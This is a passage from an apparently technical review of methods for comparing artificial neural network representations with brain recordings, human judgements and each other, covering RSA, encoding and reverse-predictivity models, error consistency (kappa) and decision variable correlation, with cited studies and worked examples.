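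A probe is a readout that the researcher trains to predict a property from activity patterns. It can use a feature no matter how little of the variance in those patterns the feature accounts for, but high accuracy doesn't show that the network learned the feature during its training. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Probes therefore need comparison models, just as RSA does. They also need separate stimuli for training and testing.

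An intervention can show whether the model uses a feature that a probe can decode. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added a multiple of that difference to the network's activity or subtracted it. This reversed the network's output for that feature without affecting its output for the other feature, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a much smaller change than the easy one, so its low variance did not make it less important to the output.

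All these methods require a guess about what the feature is. Interventions usually target features that an earlier analysis has found, so they can confirm a feature's role but cannot rule out other features. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the model's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which of its answers the known features do not explain. In their small networks, this check would immediately show that the easy feature cannot explain the second answer, but nobody can list all the relevant behaviours of a large language model.

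### What a pass and a fail establish

A model passes the check if its matrix agrees with the predicted matrix better than the comparison models' matrices do, and better than it agrees with the rival predictions. Passing shows that the property, or something that groups these stimuli in the same way, substantially affects the geometry of that layer. If the comparison models differ from the model only in their training, passing also shows that training contributed to the effect. The model may also represent other properties that account for less variance, so passing does not show that it has learned only what the researcher intended. Finding out whether the model uses the property requires the intervention or behavioural test.

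A failed test shows that the property has little effect on the distances between these stimuli in the layer tested. The model may still contain the property in another layer, in a low-variance direction, or in a form that produces a different matrix, as in the "exclusive or" example. A failure is more informative if a model known to have the property passes the same test, and probes and tests with feature-specific stimuli also don't detect it in the model being tested.

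The researcher can add an artificial feature of known size to the activity patterns to measure how large a feature must be for the check to detect it. In the two-unit example, deleting the hidden feature would lower the correlation to 0.95 only if the feature shifted activity by about 5.6, more than half as much as the topic does. If copies of the model trained from different seeds correlate at only 0.95, comparing their whole matrices could miss any feature that shifts activity by less than 5.6.

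## Comparing a model with brain data

Two networks may have similar representations because their developers used similar images, labels and architectures. No developer trained the brain, so a match between a network and a brain can't come from a shared training recipe. The comparison is still only partly independent, because the researcher chooses the stimuli, and it isn't independent if the network has learned from brain recordings.

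Comparisons between models and brain data became common after 2014, when networks trained to recognise objects matched inferior temporal (IT) cortex better than earlier models, which mostly relied on hand-designed features. Yamins and colleagues showed this by predicting neural responses. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte showed it by comparing representational geometries, and concluded that supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, might explain IT but that unsupervised models did not. According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), these successes did much to revive artificial networks as models of the brain, and researchers have since applied the same approach to many other brain areas.

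### Training on a few broad categories

Many networks that are compared with brains learn to distinguish 1,000 classes of object, or even individual images. Mehta and Bonner asked whether such fine distinctions are necessary. They computed the principal components of a pretrained network's activity for all the ImageNet training images, then split the images at the median of each component, so that three components give 2³ = 8 classes. They then trained networks from scratch on 2 to 64 such classes, with the same images, architecture and settings as a 1,000-class network.

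The human data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains fMRI responses from eight people who each saw about 10,000 photographs. The monkey data came from electrodes in two macaques that saw more than 22,000 images of objects. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network. A *t*-test across the eight people identified the same networks as a bootstrap over images, so the human result doesn't depend on one or two individuals. Larger architectures showed the same pattern, although Mehta and Bonner trained only one network per condition with these architectures.

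Training on coarse classes based on raw pixel values led to a worse match than no training at all. Training on eight hand-built classes, which separated natural from artificial, small from large, and indoor from outdoor, matched the human brain data as well as training on the 1,000 classes, so the benefit doesn't depend on taking the labels from a pretrained network. In early visual cortex, training made little difference, and the untrained network had the highest score in macaque V1.

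The eight-class network did even better on human judgements of similarity, matching them more closely than the 1,000-class network or any of the large pretrained models in the comparison. The judgements came from 12,340 people, who made 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three images.

Like other scores over all pairs, these scores may mostly reflect agreement about broad categories. Mehta and Bonner also scored each object concept separately, and the eight-class network had the higher average in all ten groups of concepts. But each concept's score still includes its distances to every other concept. For each of the 205 living things, only 204 of the 1,853 distances (11%) are to other living things. The result is good evidence that a few broad distinctions can produce the broad organisation of human vision. As Mehta and Bonner acknowledge, people also recognise far more than eight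 categories, which requires further learning.

### Guiding a network with brain activity

Brain data can also serve as a training signal. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to classify photographs while matching their penultimate layer to human brain activity. Each network was matched to one of seven visual regions, from V1 up to the temporal-occipital area, with five seeds per region.

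Networks guided by brain responses to images were harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels, often too slightly for people to notice. Guidance from higher-level brain regions made the networks more robust. Networks guided by random noise, or by brain responses to the wrong images, were less robust, so the benefit came from the brain's responses to the images rather than from having an extra training target.

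Brain guidance may affect robustness by changing which spatial frequencies a network uses. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes, and high frequencies carry its fine texture. Shao and colleagues measured each network's reliance on a frequency band by how much of the attack's energy fell in that band. Across the guided and control networks, robustness correlated at 0.98 with reliance on a middle band, 28 to 56 cycles per image, that people need to recognise objects. Its correlation with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image was 0.87.

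They then tested the explanation directly by training new networks on sets in which 30% or 50% of the images kept their structure only in a chosen frequency band. Emphasising the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Emphasising low frequencies improved it slightly, even though this changed the networks' frequency reliance much more than brain guidance had. The correlation of 0.98 had therefore not identified the cause. RSA also showed that the new networks' geometries were hardly closer, if at all, to those of the human brain, so a network can acquire a more human-like preference for certain frequencies without a more human-like geometry.

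### Learning by prediction

A model's match to brain data might also support a theory of how the brain learns. According to predictive coding, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and learns from the local prediction error. Most artificial networks instead use backpropagation, which sends an error signal through the whole network. Earlier predictive-coding networks matched brain data poorly. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) built new ones, trained them on video, and compared them with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, two standard networks trained on labelled photographs.

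The brain data were responses to the 515 photographs that all participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen. Gütlin and colleagues fitted the networks' features to the brain data before computing the RSA scores, as Storrs and colleagues did in their nine-architecture study. They then corrected the scores for the noise ceiling. They compared each new network with two standard networks in seven visual regions, making 14 comparisons per new network.

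| New networks | Comparisons | Significantly better than the standard network | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local learning | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Backpropagation (two versions) | 28 | 16 | 2 |
| Local learning, with the prediction subtracted from the input (two versions) | 28 | 2 | 21 |

The table shows that a network can learn locally and still match the brain data, which earlier predictive-coding networks had failed to do. It doesn't show that local learning improves the match, because local learning scored higher in half of its comparisons and backpropagation in 57%. The standard networks also differ from the new ones in architecture and training data, so their lower scores can't be due to the learning rule alone. The two versions closest to the classic theory did worst, mainly in higher visual areas.

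The comparison with PredNet, the best-known earlier predictive-coding network, is better controlled because PredNet learned from the same videos and was almost the same size. All five trained versions of the new network outperformed PredNet in all seven regions. An untrained version did not differ significantly from PredNet in any region, so the new architecture was not enough by itself to produce the advantage.

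Gütlin and colleagues also separated each network's top-down predictions from its bottom-up features. The predictions explained some variance in the brain responses that the bottom-up features did not explain. In three groups of regions, the locally trained network's predictions explained more of this extra variance than those of a version trained with ordinary backpropagation. This result supports the theory more specifically than the overall scores do.

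### Language models

Studies of language models and the brain use encoding models more often than RSA. In these studies, how researchers divide the data can determine which model predicts brain responses best. An influential study reported that transformers that read from left to right, such as GPT-2, predict brain responses to language better than other models, but it assigned individual stimuli to the training and test sets at random. Neighbouring parts of a text often share a topic, and brain recordings made close together share slow changes in the signal. A random split puts such neighbours in both sets, so a regression can score well without capturing much about language.

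*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* kept neighbouring stimuli together and tested 36 of the original models plus eight newer ones. Left-to-right transformers no longer consistently outperformed either transformers that read in both directions or recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Models that give each word the same pattern in every context still predicted brain data less well than all the others.

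RSA with a fixed model needs no training set, so it avoids this error. But two sentences presented close together may have similar patterns in both the model and the brain because of their shared topic and slow changes in the signal. Leaving out pairs from the same passage is a simple check.

A robust match between a language model and a brain may not come from language. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared vision and language models with visual cortex responses to 1,000 captioned photographs in four people and six macaques. The models predicted early and late visual areas with markedly similar success in the two species. Because macaques can't read captions, the researchers suggest that language models predict visual cortex because text reflects regularities of the visual world.

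### Why RSA and encoding models can disagree

Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, ranks vision models partly by how well they predict the responses of single neurons. As *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes it, a regression is fitted on 90% of the images to predict each neuron's responses from a model layer, then tested on the other 10%. This repeats until every image has been tested. The score is the median, across neurons, of the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

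An example shows how such a score can rank models differently from RSA. Suppose 64 stimuli cover every combination of six yes-or-no features. A brain region has three voxels, and each responds to only one of the first three features. The "uneven" model has the same three features, but the third is ten times as strong as the others. The "partial" model has only the first two. The "surplus" model has all six at equal strength. The RSA score below is the Pearson correlation between squared distances.

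| Model | RSA score | Brain variance explained by the model | Model variance explained by the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Partial | 0.81 | 67% | 100% |
| Surplus | 0.69 | 100% | 50% |

*(The explained variance is an average over voxels or units, without noise.)*

The partial model ranks first with RSA and last with the encoding model. The encoding model's regression can reduce the weight of the uneven model's third feature and give no weight to the surplus model's extra features, but it cannot add a feature that the partial model lacks. RSA does not reweight features, so the uneven model's third feature contributes 100 times as much to its squared distances as either of the others.

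Because regression can reweight a model's features, it makes models harder to tell apart on real data. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) found that regression scores on macaque recordings had a standard deviation below 0.03 across markedly different architectures.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used both regression and RSA to compare 47 image and video models with fMRI responses from ten people who had watched three-second video clips. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain responses as well as another person's responses did, or better, in almost every region, but the models did not reach that level with RSA.

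Encoding models and RSA sometimes agree about which model is best. V-JEPA 2, which learns from videos without labels, came first overall with both, so the 2014 conclusion about unsupervised models no longer holds. Mehta and Bonner also found similar trends with the two methods. When the rankings differ, the researcher has to decide whether the relative strength of features matters. An encoding model is the better test if a later stage of the brain could easily reweight the features, while RSA is better if the claim concerns the geometry itself.

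### Predicting a model from the brain

An encoding model does not penalise a network for features that the brain lacks, as the surplus model shows. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore added a test in the opposite direction. Let *X* hold the activity of the model's units and *Y* that of the recorded neurons, with one row per image. The two regressions are

forward: *Y* ≈ *XW*

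reverse: *X* ≈ *YV*,

where *W* and *V* are the fitted weights. The forward score measures how much of the neurons' activity the model can explain, and the reverse score how much of the units' activity the neurons can explain.

The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. The neurons were in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the images included 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object (such as bears, faces, chairs and planes) on various backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or artistic variations.

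Models that predicted the neurons well explained about 50% of the variance in neural responses, but many of these models' units could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, the predictions were about equally good in both directions.

The argument depends on this comparison between monkeys because electrodes record only a small, noisy sample of IT, which could make the reverse predictions fail even for a perfect model. The same kind of sample predicted another monkey's neurons, so sparse recording can't be the whole explanation. It could still contribute, because a model layer may have thousands of units that vary in more ways than a small sample of neurons can capture. Researchers can check this by adding neurons gradually. If the reverse score stops rising while it is still low, a larger sample is unlikely to close the gap.

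Linear regression can also miss a close relationship. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained copies of one network that differed only in their seed, then predicted one copy's units from another's. Before the nonlinearity at the end of each layer, a linear map worked well. After the nonlinearity, it worked only moderately well in the middle layers, even though the copies had the same architecture and training. The predictions improved when the team undid the nonlinearity *f*, applied a linear map *W* and then applied *f* again:

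predicted activity = *f*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)*W*).

Some model units that appear to have no counterpart in the brain might be predictable with a better mapping. As a general rule, Thobani and colleagues propose choosing the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal from another as accurately as possible, then using the same set between the model and the brain. Because animals can be predicted from each other in both directions, the rule also requires that the model and the brain predict each other.

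Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the rest "unique". The common units were more relevant to behaviour and generalised across species. In York University's announcement, Kar says that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use. The regressions alone don't establish this. Removing the unique units and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how much the network depends on them.

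In the abstract of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that increasing model capacity and optimising a network for a single task can improve the forward score but make the reverse score worse. Training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve both scores. In *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks*, Kostousov and Kaushik (2026) propose controlling the geometry during training with a penalty that sets how quickly the variance falls from one principal component to the next, then measuring both scores. This could show whether the geometry itself contributes to the gap between them.

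Extra features in the model lower the RSA score, from a perfect 1 to 0.69 in the toy example. Because RSA gives the same score in both directions, the score alone can't distinguish a model with extra features from one that lacks some. Regressions in both directions, from the model to the brain data and from the brain data to the model, can distinguish the two cases.

### Matching a region's relations to other regions

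A good model of V1 should match V1 better than it matches areas much further along the visual pathway. To test for this, Höfling and colleagues scored one region of a person's brain against every visual region of another person's brain, which gives an alignment pattern. They then scored a model layer in the same way.

Suppose V1 in one person scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 with V1, V4 and a face-selective area in another person. Model A scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with the same three areas, and model B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Both models match V1 equally well, but the correlation between the model's pattern of scores and the brain's is 1 for A and −0.87 for B. A similar pattern alone is not enough, because a model with scores of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 would also have a correlation of 1. Höfling and colleagues therefore require both a high score for the region and a similar pattern.

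The analysis used 19 visual regions and 102 test clips that every participant had seen ten times. The patterns were very consistent across participants. In six regions, they also resembled the strength of the physical connections between regions more closely than chance would predict. Those connections were measured in 1,065 other people.

In most brain regions, several quite different models effectively tied for the highest usual RSA score. Their alignment patterns differed sharply, and none matched the brain's pattern as closely as other people's patterns did. V-JEPA 2 had the best usual scores overall, but its alignment pattern matched the brain's poorly in most regions. Requiring both a high RSA score and a brain-like alignment pattern ruled out most of the tied models.

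Höfling and colleagues' definition of a tie exaggerates how many models were equivalent. They counted a model as tied if its average score fell within the confidence interval of the best model's average. Testing the difference between two models' scores within each person could separate models that this rule counts as tied. The brain patterns also had an advantage over the models, because they were fMRI data compared with other fMRI data. The analysis did not simulate voxel averaging in the models, so some of their shortfall may come from the measurement.

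### Which parts of the response a model predicts

Two sources can predict a region with equal accuracy and still capture different parts of its response. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* measures this in three steps:

1. Divide the repeated responses to each image into two halves and predict each half from the other. Repeat this for many random divisions, and find the directions in voxel space that the predictions recover consistently. Each direction receives a weight for its consistency.
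2. Predict the region's responses from a source, which can be a model or another person's brain. The predicted patterns span a subspace of the voxel space.
3. For each direction *u* of length 1, compute its coverage, ‖*Q*ᵀ*u*‖², where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular axes of length 1 that span the subspace. Coverage is 1 if *u* lies in the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

The recovery profile is the weighted average of the coverage over the first *k* directions. If two directions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a source that recovers only the first has a profile of 1 at *k* = 1 and 0.8 at *k* = 2. A source that recovers only the second has a profile of 0 at *k* = 1 and 0.2 at *k* = 2.

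The study used responses in regions V1 to V4 from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset to the 515 photographs they all saw. The three most consistent directions accounted for 88.6% of the total weight on average. With another person's brain as the source, average coverage was 0.959 for the first direction and 0.868 for the first ten. People therefore share the main directions almost completely and the weaker ones somewhat less.

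The models were four image classifiers, each in a trained and an untrained version. In some cases, the two versions predicted the brain response about equally well but recovered different directions in it. Untrained networks often score as well as trained ones in early visual cortex, but even when the scores are equal, training may have improved the prediction of some parts of the response and worsened that of others.

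### The case for one-directional scores

Many researchers want a model only to predict brain responses, for example to choose images that should activate a region strongly. For this purpose, surplus features do no harm if the predictions are accurate. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a tool, which only has to predict, from a computational model of the brain, which should also work in a similar way. They say that conventional scores may be enough for a tool.

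Requiring the recorded neurons to predict every model unit would also be too strict. A model of the whole visual system should contain features that a small sample of IT neurons lacks, since other areas may use them. A low reverse score, meaning that the neurons predict the model's units poorly, is therefore most informative when a comparison between animals shows how well the same recordings predict another animal's neurons. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) makes variation between individuals the general standard. A model passes only if its internal activity differs from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's, and its behaviour also matches.

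Networks can have surplus units and still be good models compared with the alternatives. Muzellec argues in a talk that they remain the strongest mechanistic hypotheses of brain function, and uses reverse predictivity to guide improvements to them. A one-directional score still identifies models that contain much of what the brain represents, but it can't show what else those models contain.

### What a brain match tells a developer

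The robustness of the brain-guided networks suggests that developers can use brain data to improve a model. A finished model's high similarity to brain data is weaker evidence of robustness, because whatever raised the score may be unrelated to adversarial attacks.

A model's brain-match score is also a poor measure of how well it performs tasks. Networks trained to name only eight classes matched visual cortex as well as networks trained on 1,000. Höfling and colleagues also point to evidence that better task performance no longer reliably means a better match to the brain, perhaps because the newest models solve the tasks in ways that brains do not.

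A match with brain data may be more useful for predicting which things people will find similar. The coarsely trained networks did well on both brain data and human judgements, and the units that Muzellec and Kar could predict from IT were also better at predicting human behaviour. But a developer who needs human-like judgements is better off comparing the model with human judgements directly, because these are usually easier to collect than brain scans and the result is easier to interpret.

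The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that, for claims about mechanism, benchmarks such as Brain-Score can't replace interventions on a system's components. These interventions are much easier in an artificial network than in a brain.

Choosing better stimuli also helps. A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte, described in Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, recommends "controversial stimuli", for which competing models make different predictions. For example, to test which of two training objectives produces a more brain-like geometry, a developer could select images that the networks trained on one objective arrange differently from those trained on the other, then collect brain responses to those images.

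## Comparing decisions as well as representations

Two networks with identical activity patterns can still answer differently if later stages weight the patterns differently. Even with identical weights, they can disagree if they use different thresholds to turn the decision variable into an answer. Suppose the decision variable for four images is −2, −1, 1 and 3 in both networks. If one network answers "dog" above 0 and the other above 2, they disagree about the third image, although their dissimilarity matrices are the same. Researchers can compare either the answers or the decision variables.

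### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate systems often agree even if they have nothing in common. If systems with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ make their errors independently, the expected share of images that both get right or both get wrong is

*c*ₑₓₚ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

For two systems that are each 80% correct, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, define error consistency as the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most that was possible:

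κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ)/(1 − *c*ₑₓₚ),

where *c*ₒᵦₛ is the observed agreement. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. With 100 images and 20 errors per system, κ depends only on how many errors the systems share.

| Images that both get wrong | Agreement on correctness | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

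Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. If two systems have the same accuracy, κ is the proportion of responses one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent. For example, copying half the responses would produce a κ of 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Agreement between people was 0.331. Agreement with people was only 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.066 for CORnet-S, which had achieved record results on Brain-Score. The two networks agreed with each other at 0.711, so CORnet-S erred more like ResNet-50 than like a person, despite its high brain score. More recent models agree better with people on other images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images unlike those in the usual training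 data, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement between models and people.

A low κ can also come from a difference in accuracy. If one system is 95% correct and the other 65%, they can agree on at most 70% of the images, even if the better system fails only where the worse one does. The agreement expected by chance is 63.5%, so κ cannot exceed 0.18. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people classify correctly half the time, because κ then equals the proportion of copied responses regardless of the model's accuracy.

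They also found that κ is noisy. With 400 images, its 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2. When they reanalysed two influential benchmarks with these intervals, the gap between people and models remained, but many differences between models were not significant.

Even a κ of 1 would not prove that two systems use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same sorted list by different steps. κ also ignores which wrong answer each system gives. If one system calls a dog a cat and the other calls it a truck, the two count as agreeing.

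### Decision variable correlation

An answer records only which side of the threshold the decision variable fell on. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare the graded quantity itself, which they decode from internal activity:

1. Choose two categories, such as cars and chairs, and collect both observers' activity patterns for the same images. An observer can be a brain or a network layer.
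2. Reduce each observer's patterns to the same number of principal components, 25 in the main analysis. Without this step, the next one is unstable when there are many units and few images.
3. In each observer, find the weighted sum of components that best separates the two categories. An image's value on this sum is its decision variable.
4. Correlate the two observers' decision variables over the images of one category at a time. This measures whether both find the same chairs car-like. A correlation over both categories would be high for any two accurate observers.
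5. Correct the correlation for noise.
6. Repeat for every pair of categories and average the results.

For the correction, the researcher splits each observer's neurons or units into two halves and decodes a decision variable from each half. Let *r*_cross be the geometric mean of the four correlations between a half of one observer and a half of the other. Let *r*_A and *r*_B be the correlations between the two halves within each observer. The corrected value is

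*r*_cross / √(*r*_A *r*_B).

For example, if the correlations between observers are all 0.3, and the halves correlate at 0.9 in the model and 0.4 in the brain, the corrected value is 0.3/√(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.5. The correction assumes that the noise is independent between halves. A network layer has no measurement noise, so the correction treats any difference between its two halves as noise.

Qian and colleagues compared 43 networks trained on ImageNet with recordings from areas V4 and IT of two macaques. The recordings covered 100 neurons per animal and 3,200 images of objects in eight categories. They also decoded answers from the same activity and computed κ, for the monkeys and a subset of the networks.

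| Pair | Decision variable correlation | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey and monkey | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Model and model | similar to the monkeys' | 0.23 |
| Model and monkey | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less its decision variables resembled the monkeys'. Across the 43 networks, the correlation between accuracy and similarity was −0.70; in a second dataset, from one monkey, it was −0.84. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average similarity of 0.27 to the monkeys and 0.69 to one another. Networks trained on larger datasets had an average similarity of 0.24 to the monkeys.

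Simple image properties may account for some of these values. Raw pixels had a decision variable correlation of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other, and a readout from pixels alone classified images with 70% accuracy. The correlation could decline as network accuracy rises partly because more accurate networks discard simple properties that the monkeys' neurons keep. Removing the part of each correlation that pixels explain would test this.

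Unlike the results in the table, the 2020 results showed networks agreeing with one another far more than people agreed with one another, and hardly agreeing with people at all. Qian and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how the earlier study obtained the networks' answers. That study averaged the probabilities of many fine-grained ImageNet classes to choose among 16 broad ones, which made the networks less accurate and gave them a shared preference for certain answers. Shared preferences raise κ between networks, and lower accuracy limits κ between networks and people. When Qian and colleagues trained a new readout for each network on one of the earlier image sets, κ between networks fell.

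Shifting the decision threshold changes κ but not the decision variable correlation. Whether excluding the threshold's effect is an advantage depends on the research question, since a system's preference for certain answers is part of its behavior.

The method also assumes that each observer uses the best linear readout. The monkeys viewed the pictures without making choices, so their decoded decision variables may differ from those they would use in a task. Qian and colleagues therefore call their score a measure of representational similarity, restricted to what matters for the task.

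This restriction distinguishes decision variable correlation from RSA. In a simulation, Qian and colleagues gave two observers shared variation that was irrelevant to the task. This raised the RSA score until it levelled off, but barely changed the decision variable correlation. On the monkey images, the two measures correlated at 0.56 across pairs of networks.

### Dissimilarity matrices from choices and judgements

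Researchers can also build a dissimilarity matrix from behaviour and compare it with a model's or a brain region's, using the same comparators as before.

One way to build a dissimilarity matrix from decisions is to use a classification task. For each image, the researcher records how often people give each answer and treats the list of proportions as the image's pattern. Suppose people call a blurred dog "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30%, a blurred cat "dog" 40% and "cat" 60%, and a blurred car "car" 90% and "truck" 10%. The squared distance between dog and cat is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and between dog and car it is 0.7² + 0.3² + 0.9² + 0.1² = 1.40. The images have to be hard enough to cause errors, because if everyone always answers correctly, the matrix only shows which images share a category. For a network, the output probabilities can replace the proportions.

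Similarity judgements can be used to measure dissimilarity without relying on people's errors. In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one that fits least. The dissimilarity of two objects is one minus the fraction of trials showing both in which the person picked the third object. The following data are invented, with ten people judging each triplet.

| Objects shown | Picked as the odd one out |
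|---|---|
| dog, cat, car | car 9, cat 1 |
| dog, cat, truck | truck 10 |
| dog, car, truck | dog 8, truck 2 |
| cat, car, truck | cat 7, truck 2, car 1 |

Dog and cat appear together 20 times, and the third object is the odd one out in 19 of them, so their dissimilarity is 0.05. The other dissimilarities are 0.85 for dog–car, 1.00 for dog–truck, 0.90 for cat–car, 0.95 for cat–truck and 0.25 for car–truck. The six values have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with toy model A and 0.77 with toy model B from the earlier sections.

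When the set of objects is large, each pair may appear in only a few choices. Mehta and Bonner used 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 concepts, but each pair appeared only about eight times on average, which makes the proportions very coarse. Researchers can instead fit a short list of values to each object so that the lists predict the choices, then compute distances between the lists.

A confusion matrix, which counts how often a system gives each answer to each category, is coarser because it doesn't identify individual images. If two systems each mistake two of ten dogs for cats, their confusion matrices have the same counts for dogs, even if the systems fail on different dogs. When they have no errors in common, κ for the dogs is −0.25.

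### Which similarity measures track behaviour

To support claims about function, comparisons of representations should give low similarity scores to models that behave differently. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, tested eight measures against this standard, using 19 vision models and 20 image datasets. They trained a linear readout on each model's activity and compared the readouts' answers in several ways, including κ, confusion matrices and output probabilities. Then they correlated each measure's similarity scores for pairs of models with the behavioural similarities of the same pairs.

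The measures that preserve overall geometry correlated most strongly with behaviour, with Procrustes distance at 0.70, linear CKA at 0.66 and RSA at 0.53. Linear predictivity, the regression score used in most encoding models, correlated at 0.30, and CCA at 0.22. Behavioural measures were also more consistent with one another (0.85 on average) than representational measures were (0.58).

Much of this ranking probably reflects how differently the trained and untrained models in the set behave. Bo and colleagues measured how well each score separated these two groups using *d*′, the difference between the group means divided by the groups' spread. Procrustes distance had a *d*′ of 3.73, compared with 0.55 for linear predictivity. Behaviour hardly separated convolutional networks from transformers (*d*′ of 0.61 at best). The study therefore gives little guidance on choosing a measure for a set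 of well-trained models, and Bo and colleagues say that finer differences remain to be tested.

Behaviour here also means the answers of linear readouts. This definition favours CKA and Procrustes distance, which Harvey and colleagues linked mathematically to the agreement between such readouts. A high score also does not guarantee that two systems share task information. Bo and colleagues cite work by Cloos and colleagues, who constructed artificial data that scored highly against brain recordings on CKA and linear predictivity without encoding the variables the task required.

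### Seeds change behaviour too

Mehrer and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their seed can have noticeably different geometries. In a conference abstract, *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) report that such networks also behave differently. They used three tasks that people had performed: recognising objects, recognising digits, and judging the orientation of a striped pattern. For each architecture, they trained as many instances as each task had human participants (36, 60 and 20) to similar overall accuracy.

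On new images, some instances were reliably more accurate than others, and some consistently preferred certain answers. Fung and colleagues also correlated the instances' responses image by image. The average correlation between two instances ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on whether the measure was accuracy, confidence, response bias or reaction time.

The abstract does not report whether the instances with the most unusual geometries also behaved most unusually, a result that would show whether variation in geometry is connected to variation in behavior.

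### When the task fixes the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive how much a network's hidden geometry can vary while its outputs stay fixed. They study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where an input *x* produces the hidden pattern *W*₁*x* and the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because *Q*⁻¹*Q* cancels. Apart from special cases, the distances between hidden patterns stay the same only if *Q* is a rotation or reflection.

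For example, suppose three stimuli have the hidden patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The squared distances between them are 2, 1 and 1. Tripling the first unit's activity and dividing its outgoing weights by three changes the distances to 10, 1 and 9 without changing any output. The hidden layer can also carry inputs that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the next layer cancels them. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs. Conversely, changing only *W*₂ gives a different function with the same hidden geometry.

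The geometry becomes unique, up to rotation and reflection, if the network solves the task with the smallest possible value of

‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²,

where *X* contains all the training inputs. The first term is the total hidden activity and the second the size of the readout weights. With one hidden unit, an input of 1 and a required output of 4, the two weights must multiply to 4. Weights of 8 and 0.5 give a sum of 64.25, while 2 and 2 give the minimum of 8. Minimising the sum thus fixes how strongly the network represents each feature, so it can no longer stretch some features relative to others.

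Minimising the size of both weight matrices instead gives a geometry that is also unique, but usually different. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still score below 1 in RSA, even though the training data fixes the geometry of each.

Braun and colleagues then found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards a unique geometry, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. An error in a readout weight does more damage when hidden activity is large, and an error in an input weight does more damage when readout weights are large. The expected loss from such errors grows with the sum above.

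The proofs cover only linear networks, but simulations with a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits gave similar results. Braun and colleagues drastically changed the geometry of its hidden representations without changing its predicted label for any training image. Most of the altered networks that computed exactly the same function were more sensitive to noise in their weights than the original.

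These results show what is possible, but not what training usually produces. Starting from small random weights, the digit network learned a geometry that reflected the digit classes, and Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favour such solutions. A practical test for a given model is to train it from several random seeds and compare the matrices of instances that give similar answers. If the matrices agree closely, the task and the training procedure together constrain the geometry. If they do not, the matrix of a single instance is a poor guide to its function.

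### Brain-like parts that matter little for the answer

A component can also resemble the brain without contributing much to the model's decisions. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this for attention heads in 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a large model has thousands of them.

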